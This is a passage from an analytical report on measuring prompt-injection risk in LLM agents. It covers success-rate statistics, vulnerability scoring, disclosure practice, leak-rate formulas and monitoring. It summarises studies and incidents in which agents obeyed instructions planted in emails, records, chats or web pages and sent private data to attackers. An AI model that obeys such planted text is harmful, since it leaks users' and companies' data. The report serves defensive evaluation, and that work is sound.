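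| *ρ* | Effective runs | Highest plausible rate after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 46 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a result with no successes, because every text did equally badly. They have to estimate it from systems where the same texts succeeded. Results for GPT-4.1 in the OMNI-LEAK tests suggest that the choice of text matters a great deal. Explicit attacks that demanded a fixed layout failed in all 450 runs, while the one that combined several tactics succeeded in about one in nine runs against the largest database. A team that had written only the fixed-layout attacks would have reported an upper limit of 0.7%, less than a tenth of the combined attack's success rate.

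Attackers look for the text that works, so the correction is also wrong to treat the ten texts as a fair sample of what they would write. A report of a clean result should therefore give the number of distinct texts as well as the number of runs, and state whether the testers could change their attacks after a failure.

The zero in the invented finding's retest has a different cause. The orchestrator had switched off the messaging tool, so no message went out. Checking the code that switches the tool off would therefore provide stronger evidence than another thousand runs.

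### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

Teams usually label each finding with a public classification so that others can compare it with known problems. The main ones serve different purposes. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security flaws, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on language models and, since December 2025, another for agentic applications. Both help developers check for common weaknesses. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' tactics and techniques, which helps security teams describe an attack step by step and look for those steps in their logs. NIST's report on adversarial machine learning defines terms for types of attack and attackers' aims.

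The purchasing assistant's flaw would get these labels:

| Classification | Labels |
|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | Agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration through an agent's tool |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection with the aim of a privacy compromise |

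"Excessive agency" means that an agent has more power than its job requires. It is the most useful label here because it identifies what to fix, while "indirect prompt injection" only describes how the attack began. None of the labels shows how often the attack works. Ticking all ten items on a list doesn't show thorough coverage either, because a team may have tried only one weak attack for each.

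### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty compared how well sixteen security frameworks cover threats to multi-agent systems. They had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats from a long technical description of such systems, and an expert in agentic AI reviewed the results. They then grouped the threats into 193 items in nine categories and scored each framework on each item: 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

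| Framework | Items scored 2 or 3 | Items scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of controls for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a broad guide, scored 48.7%. The US Defense Innovation Unit's responsible-AI guidelines scored lowest, at 6.2%.

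The right-hand column is more informative than the ranking because it shows that even the top-ranked framework offers a specific remedy for only 28 of the 193 items. Most of what the paper calls coverage is therefore indirect. The weakest category was non-determinism, the tendency of agents to behave differently on identical inputs, with a mean score of 1.231 across all sixteen frameworks. Data leakage had the second-lowest mean, 1.340, and the best framework for it, the Defense Department's toolkit, averaged only 1.71. A red team looking for leaks will therefore get less help from these frameworks than one looking for memory poisoning, which had the highest mean at 1.578.

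Nguyen and colleagues claim in their abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category, but their scores contradict this. On a scale from 1 to 3, OWASP averaged 2.16 for identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 58% of the items scored 2 or more. They probably meant the weaker claim they make in a caption, that most frameworks lack meaningful coverage in every category.

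The comparison has other limits. The paper describes an expert review of the threats, but it doesn't describe a second person scoring the frameworks, so it's hard to know how far another reader would agree with the scores. Every item counts equally, whether it is a common way to steal data or a quirk of an unusual planning method. Five items got the lowest score from all sixteen frameworks, but one of these is a leftover category called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could cover by name. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the threats are plausible but unconfirmed. Their scores can help readers choose which documents to read, but they don't show that following any of the frameworks makes an attack less likely to succeed.

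### Why CVE and CVSS fit badly

A CVE entry gives a publicly known flaw a number and names the affected product, usually with its versions. CVSS rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Together they work well when the flaw is in a piece of code and an update removes it.

Prompt injection often lacks both of these features. The weakness may lie in the combination of a model, a set of permissions and a default setting, as in the ServiceNow case, where the vendor replied that the system worked as designed. A supplier can also change a hosted model without giving customers a version number to check. EchoLeak received a CVE entry, but Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so the entry informed customers about the flaw without giving them a reason to update.

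CVSS does not record how often an attack succeeds. Its current version, 4.0, has a yes-or-no field for whether an attack depends on special conditions, such as winning a race between two processes, so an injection that works half the time and one that works once in 2,000 attempts could get the same score. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, a blog post from a company that sells AI security, adds that CVSS handles chained attacks poorly and that analysts score flaws inconsistently. EchoLeak fits both complaints, since it chained several bypasses and Microsoft and NIST scored it differently.

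### OWASP's scoring proposal

OWASP has proposed an extension called AIVSS. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. (This is Ken Huang, not the Huang of Microsoft's haggling experiments.) AIVSS keeps the CVSS score as a base and raises it according to what the agent can do. An assessor gives ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. With *B* for the CVSS 4.0 score and *F* for the sum of the ten factors, the calculation is

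uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*.

*T* is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 0.67 to 1.0, with lower values for better mitigation.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 before the fix. The assistant acts without approval and natural language drives its tools, so those two factors get 1 each. It has no long-term memory and can't modify itself, so those get 0. The other six get 0.5 each, which makes *F* = 5. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, and with no mitigation the final score is 7.9, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity.

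The uplift is an improvement in one respect, because it reflects the extra damage the same database flaw does if an agent can read the records, interpret them and email them out. CVSS 4.0 also scores harm to other connected systems separately, and OWASP tells assessors to include everything the hijacked agent can reach through its tools and through other agents.

OWASP writes that agents require a shift "from 'exploitability' to 'probability'", but the formula leaves out the measured success rate. If the success rate in the invented finding were 1.75% instead of 17.5%, the score would still be 7.9. Non-determinism can even move the score in the wrong direction. If the assistant were more erratic and that factor rose from 0.5 to 1, the score would rise to 8.1, although the attack might work less often. The report therefore has to give the success rate alongside the score.

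OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It advises treating all scores within a severity band as equal. That advice is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the AIVSS formula, which adds up ten three-step ratings as if their steps were equal. OWASP is also working on decision trees that would lead from the circumstances of a flaw to an action. An owner deciding whether to switch off a tool immediately might find those more useful than a numerical score.

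### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Large vendors generally pay for an injection only if it does harm. Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. It covers attacks that change a victim's account or steal their data, including through indirect injection. Google directs people who have only made a model write something objectionable to a feedback form. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot likewise excludes injections that affect only the person who typed them.

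The rule filters out thousands of reports of silly chatbot output. It also encourages researchers to build the whole attack, because they earn nothing for showing that a model follows instructions planted in an email unless data also leaks. Vendors, in turn, are encouraged to block the route the data took and close the report, even if the model still follows planted instructions.

Unreliable attacks cause problems for both vendors and researchers. If an attack works once in 500 attempts, a vendor's analyst who tries it ten times will most likely see nothing and may reject the report. A researcher can avoid this by submitting the number of runs, the logs of the successful ones and the system's settings.

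### Publishing attack details or withholding them

With ordinary software, researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish after the fix. Prompt injection disrupts this practice because the vendor may be able to block only one attack route, while the model's underlying weakness remains and other products share it.

In OMNI-LEAK, Naik and colleagues withheld their full set of attacks "for ethical and security purposes" and gave it only to the paper's reviewers, but they printed an example of each of the four attack types, so readers can see most of how the attacks work. In LeakDojo, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues released all their code and printed the copying instructions from the attacks they tested, along with two new instructions designed to get past a detector. They gave transparency and reproducibility as their reasons, asked readers to use the techniques responsibly, and kept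 their own tests away from real systems.

The best argument for publishing attacks is that others can check the work. Outsiders can run LeakDojo's attacks on a new model or their own document store, but the OMNI-LEAK texts were withheld, so outsiders can't find out whether Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the email attack because it is robust or because those ten texts were weak. Publicity can also speed up a fix. Cline's maintainers removed the vulnerable job on the day Khan described it publicly.

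Publishing a working injection is risky because it is ordinary text that anyone can paste, and the Gray Swan contests showed that attacks effective against a resistant model often work on others. Companies that run their own systems may take months to change a vulnerable setting. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may train their models on the published attacks, and the models may then resist only those.

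OWASP sets *T* at 0.97 for a flaw with a demonstration because, it argues, the gap between a demonstration and a real attack is negligible. The attack needs no programming, and offensive AI agents can turn a description into a working version. If that's right, publishing the exact text of an attack is dangerous, but withholding it while describing the method would delay attackers only briefly.

Withholding details is therefore easier to justify for flaws in a particular product that the vendor can still fix, because a few weeks' delay protects customers and does little harm to other researchers. For general techniques that are already public, secrecy mainly hinders the people who test defences. In both cases, researchers can publish the threat model, the number of attempts, the definition of success and the results at each stage straight after the fix, and share the exact texts only with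 the vendor and with testers who agree to keep them private. Naik and colleagues could still do this by opening their archive to other research groups.

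## From an exercise result to the risk of a deployed system

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works once the tester has put it in place. The frequency of leaks from a deployed system also depends on how many people use it, what they ask, who is allowed to read the sensitive data and which controls stop that data from leaving. The same success rate can therefore mean one leak a week in one system and one in several years in another.

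### From a success rate to leaks per day

Once an attacker has planted something in a system,

expected leaks per day = *N* × *r* × *s* × *u*,

where *N* is the number of daily requests from users who may read the sensitive data, *r* is the share of those requests for which the system reads the planted item, *s* is the share of those exposures in which the agents try to send the data out, and *u* is the share of those attempts that nothing blocks. The formula treats the four factors as independent, which is only roughly true. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied coverage by trigger rate in LeakDojo, one prediction was nearly twice the measured leakage.

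In the OMNI-LEAK paper, Naik and colleagues warn that a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days in a company of 100 people. This works out if each person makes one request a day, for a total of 500 requests and one expected leak. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

That calculation assumes that all 100 employees are allowed to read the social security numbers and that every request reads the planted record. Suppose instead that five people have access and a tenth of their requests read it. The expected number of leaks per day is 5 × 0.1 × 1/500 = 0.001, so the mean wait is 1,000 working days, or about four years. The wait is 200 times longer, although the success rate hasn't changed. There is still a 22% chance of a leak in the first 250 working days.

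In both cases *u* is 1 because OMNI-LEAK counted an attack as successful only when the data reached the attacker's address. An owner should multiply by a further share only to account for a block that was missing during the test.

The wait can shrink quickly. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Situation | Expected leaks per day | Mean wait in working days |
|---|---|---|
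| Five users with access, one request each, a tenth read the planted record, 1 in 500 succeeds | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| The attacker plants more records, so half the requests read one | 0.005 | 200 |
| A better text succeeds 1 time in 50 | 0.05 | 20 |
| The agents also run on a timer, adding four requests per user each day | 0.25 | 4 |
| The owner blocks 95% of attempts to send data out | 0.0125 | 80 |

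An attacker who keeps replacing texts that fail will also end up nearer the success rate of the best text than the average.

The figure of 1 in 500 is uncertain. It matches the result for o4-mini with the smallest database, where one run in 500 leaked. Even if the runs were independent, a single leak is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The 1,000-day wait could therefore be as short as nine months or longer than a century.

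In those 500 runs, o4-mini failed to answer the user's harmless question 47 times, though it had answered correctly every time without an attack. Employees would probably see dozens of strange answers for each leak, and someone might report the problem before any data got out.

The formula leaves out how likely anyone is to plant something and how much damage a leak does. In OMNI-LEAK, the first successful email contains every social security number, so the chance of at least one leak matters more than the expected number of leaks.

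### Tests close to real use

No published study seems to have taken a system's red-team results and then counted that system's real leaks. Two studies from 2026 come closer than most.

*BrowseSafe++* (Yuetian Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier and a set of search patterns picked out about 1.1 million distinct pages. Three language models voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent, and 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes. The researchers placed the injections, unchanged, in rewritten versions of the pages, and added some from an earlier collection.

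Seven agents then attempted 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When a program could revise the injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

Some of that rise may come from the number of attempts alone. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts, each with a 0.49% chance of success, would succeed at least once on 27% of tasks, so the revisions seem to have helped a great deal. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation with a 2.05% chance gives 73%, more than twice the measured rate, so there must have been many tasks on which every version of the attack failed.

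The low rates apply to an attacker who leaves a fixed text on a public page for any agent to read, while the high rates apply to one who can watch the agent fail and try again, perhaps on their own copy of the product. Someone who plants a record in a company's internal database usually can't see why an attack failed, so their chance of success is probably in between. The sample also misses any injection that neither the classifier nor the search patterns detected.

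Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran OpenClaw on a server with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet, all on test accounts. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models. Total success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%, but depended heavily on the channel, as these results for three of the models show:

| Channel (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 |
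|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 34% | 50% |
| Links to code repositories (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total (169) | 10.7% | 27.2% | 27.8% |

Group chat accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Through the other channels, 3 of 154 attacks succeeded, or about 2%. OpenClaw passed messages from group members to the model in the same role as requests from its user, so all five models followed strangers' instructions every time. An owner should therefore weight each channel by how much outside text arrives through it, not by how many attacks the testers wrote for it. Zhao and colleagues say that their test can't replace long-term measurement across different organisations.

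Researchers can also sample deployed products directly. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) selected 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms to measure how many reveal their hidden system prompts. A similar survey of internal company assistants would need the companies' cooperation.

### Why exercises overstate the risk

Many testers place the attack by hand, which sets *r* to 1. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier tests where the store contained only the attacker's text or the user's question had to include a special trigger. In the *raginject* example, leaving out retrieval would raise the success rate from 21% to 58%.

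Real injections can also be in places that never reach the model. Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of the injections site operators had placed on their own sites were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. A system that gives its model only the page's text wouldn't expose the model to these injections.

An injection that reaches the model may still fail to hijack it. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that keeps suspicious pages out of the model's context. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the filter removed text from the context, but the researchers confirmed no hijacks even without it, so they couldn't tell whether the filter had prevented any.

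Hand placement exaggerates less when the attacker is skilled enough to use something like Chang and colleagues' trigger fragments.

Testers also often switch off defences that a customer would have on. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time with no defence, 41.0% with a content filter, 23.4% with added rules and markers in the prompt, and 8.7% with the full set. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated. An owner who uses the lowest figure is therefore assuming that attackers won't improve. LeakDojo's input filter, for example, failed once the researchers disguised their request.

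The age of the models tested is a weaker reason for comfort. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that control robot arms, including some built on GPT-6 generation models, and indirect injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. Those percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11, so the sample may have been very small, and controlling a robot arm is very different from searching contracts. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that newer models can help. Their adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 8% of tasks when the goal was to make it change something, such as a file or a message, and on 41% when a false or altered answer was enough. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 29% and 81%. Some current models are clearly harder to misuse than others, but neither of these was safe against a persistent attacker.

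The scoring method can bias a measured attack success rate in either direction. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model scored 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check scored 15.4% as successful.

### Why exercises understate the risk

The BrowseSafe++ results show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss, and short exercises miss more. In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. They suggest that participants had found working strategies and begun to reuse them. A team that stopped after 500 attempts would not have seen this rise.

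Testing an agent without memory can't show what it will do after weeks of use, and would miss an attack like the editable rulebook in *Agents of Chaos*. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that an agent's earlier messages and observations shape each new decision, so its behavior may change after several rounds.

Testing the parts separately causes another kind of error. When OMNI-LEAK's attackers tried to copy private data into the public table, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every implicit attack as a lone SQL agent. With an orchestrator above it and the smallest database, it failed about once in 78 runs. A model can also follow an injection that it recognizes as an attack in a separate test. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages, and separately to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where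 a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack when classifying it. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist injections as an agent.

The main limitation of testing with invented data is that it doesn't show how much harm a real leak could cause. A tester who plants one false record checks whether that record leaks. A real system may also hold secrets that the designer of a test database wouldn't think to include, such as the stray access tokens that NVIDIA's testers found. There is little evidence on whether models are more or less likely to leak invented data than real data.

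Finally, the system changes after the test. Reid and colleagues consider an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool to be, in effect, a different agent. Even a change in how the system prepares web pages can matter. In experiments by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed injected instructions several times more often when pages were converted to plain text than when they kept their structure. A developer who simplifies pages to save money may therefore raise *s* without changing the model.

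Reid and colleagues suggest correcting for such gaps with a safety factor. If a simulation fails at rate *p*, the owner assumes a rate of *p* × *n* in deployment, with a larger *n* for a less realistic simulation. This is sensible, but if the test finds no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor. The owner should then start from the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the test result. A factor applied to the attack success rate also can't correct a wrong guess about exposure, which changed the OMNI-LEAK estimate by a factor of 200.

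### What each kind of evidence can supply

No kind of evidence covers the whole formula.

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Success per exposure, with repeats and controls | How often real requests would read the text |
| Live exercises | Unplanned routes, and the effects of memory and reputation | Any success rate |
| Competitions | What many persistent people can achieve | Chains of agents, and products with their usual filters |
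| Flaws in products | A complete route past real defences | How often it works and how many customers it affects |
| Attacks outside exercises | Whether anyone is trying | Private attempts and unnoticed leaks |

The rates these sources report can't be averaged, but some findings recur even though the sources have very different weaknesses. In OMNI-LEAK, EchoLeak and the ServiceNow case, the attacker used an authorized user's permissions, so access controls didn't help even though they worked correctly. The agreement makes this finding more credible, because a university team with a toy database and a security company seeking publicity are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

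Attacks in ordinary business language also work in several settings, including EchoLeak's email, the ServiceNow ticket and LeakDojo's disguised requests. A red team that tries only obvious commands to ignore earlier instructions will probably underestimate the risk.

The sources agree less about the effect of adding agents, which helped the attacker in some tests and hindered the attacker in others.

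### Many demonstrations, few confirmed incidents

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can use prompt injection to steal data, yet there are hardly any publicly confirmed thefts. There are four plausible explanations for this, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Few serious attackers try, because stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws are easier to use | Injections stay crude until they pay better than the alternatives | Most injections found on public pages are junk, pranks or promotion |
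| Attackers try but usually fail | Company logs contain many attempts and few completed leaks | Injections from real pages succeeded on at most 4% of tasks when replayed |
| Leaks happen, but nobody notices or reports them | Searches of old logs turn up leaks | Most injections are invisible to users, and the logs are private |
| Few systems yet combine private data, outside text and a way out | Incidents rise with deployment, even if attacks don't improve | Little public data |

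A rough estimate suggests that the first two explain much of the shortage of confirmed thefts from public web pages. If the replay rates applied once to each of the 58,036 pages in Chen and colleagues' collection, unscreened agents would have obeyed about 280 to 2,300 injections. In Khodayari and colleagues' scan, 13 of 15,387 injections aimed to steal data. At that rate, the obeyed injections would have caused about two thefts at most. The two collections differ in many ways, so this number could easily be several times too high or too low, but the shortage isn't surprising.

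The estimate doesn't apply to emails, support tickets and uploaded files, which a thief who wanted one company's data would be more likely to use. The third explanation is harder to dismiss for attacks through those routes. The break-in at Cline became public partly because the attacker published an altered program that anyone could examine. A thief who only copied some contracts would leave much less for outsiders to find.

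How much a year without known incidents should reassure an owner depends on which explanation is right. It is mildly reassuring if attacks usually fail because defences work. If few people have tried, it is almost no evidence about the system's security, and the risk could rise as soon as someone finds a profitable method. An owner can look for unnoticed leaks by placing made-up records among the real ones and searching outgoing traffic for them. Finding one would show that the system leaks, but finding none wouldn't rule out leaks by routes that the logs don't cover.

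### Testing in stages and after every change

No single test supplies all four factors, so Reid and colleagues recommend four stages that gradually expose the system to more real-world conditions. Each stage can provide some of the values the formula needs.

1. **Simulation and probing.** Simplified scenarios give a first estimate of *s* and show which attacks deserve more work.
2. **Sandboxed testing.** An isolated copy with realistic documents, permissions and tools shows whether the system retrieves the attack and whether anything blocks the data.
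3. **A pilot.** A small group uses the system for real work under close supervision, which supplies actual values for *N* and *r*.
4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** Logs show whether the earlier estimates hold and reveal failures that nobody tested for.

The owner can measure *r* in a pilot without attacking anyone, by placing a harmless marked record somewhere an outsider could write and counting how often ordinary requests fetch it. If a result contradicts an earlier stage, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before going further. They also warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once people supervise the system less closely.

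Repeating every test after each change would take a lot of work. An attack that works once in 500 attempts needs about 1,500 independent runs to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and people still have to review the results and keep the test copy up to date. An owner can use the formula to decide which tests to repeat.

| Change | Factor most affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, system prompt or page format | *s* | Past attacks, plus new ones that adapt to the changed system |
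| New document source, embedding model or reranker | *r* | Retrieval of planted items |
| More users, or wider permissions | *N* | The calculation, and a check of what the new users can read |
| New tool, or a new address that agents may contact | *u*, and sometimes *s* | Complete attacks, including attempts to send data out |
| New long-term memory | *r* and *s* | Attacks spread over several sessions |

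Some changes, such as an update to a hosted model, happen without the owner's knowledge. Running a small fixed set of attacks every week can catch a large drop in resistance. It won't measure the remaining risk, because the supplier may have trained the model on similar attacks.

Monitoring has drawbacks too, mainly false alarms. The best text detector in BrowseSafe++, which its developers trained on the same collection, wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in their original HTML format, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3%. In Khodayari and colleagues' scan, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. At that rate, a million pages would include about eight real injections, and the better detector would raise some 13,500 false alarms. An agent that reads a public support inbox probably encounters injections more often, but its owner still has to decide what happens to each flagged page.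 Blocking them all interrupts legitimate work, and asking a person to check thousands makes careless approval more likely.

Checking actions instead of pages can produce fewer interruptions. Zhao and colleagues combined an input filter with rules that examine each tool call before it runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex, none of their 169 attacks succeeded against this combination. On 123 ordinary tasks, the rules stopped or sent for review 9 of 899 tool calls, about one per 14 tasks. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the environment and attacks they tested, and they expect more interruptions in systems with more to protect. Owners of other systems would have to write rules for their own tools and data, and update the rules whenever the tools or data change.
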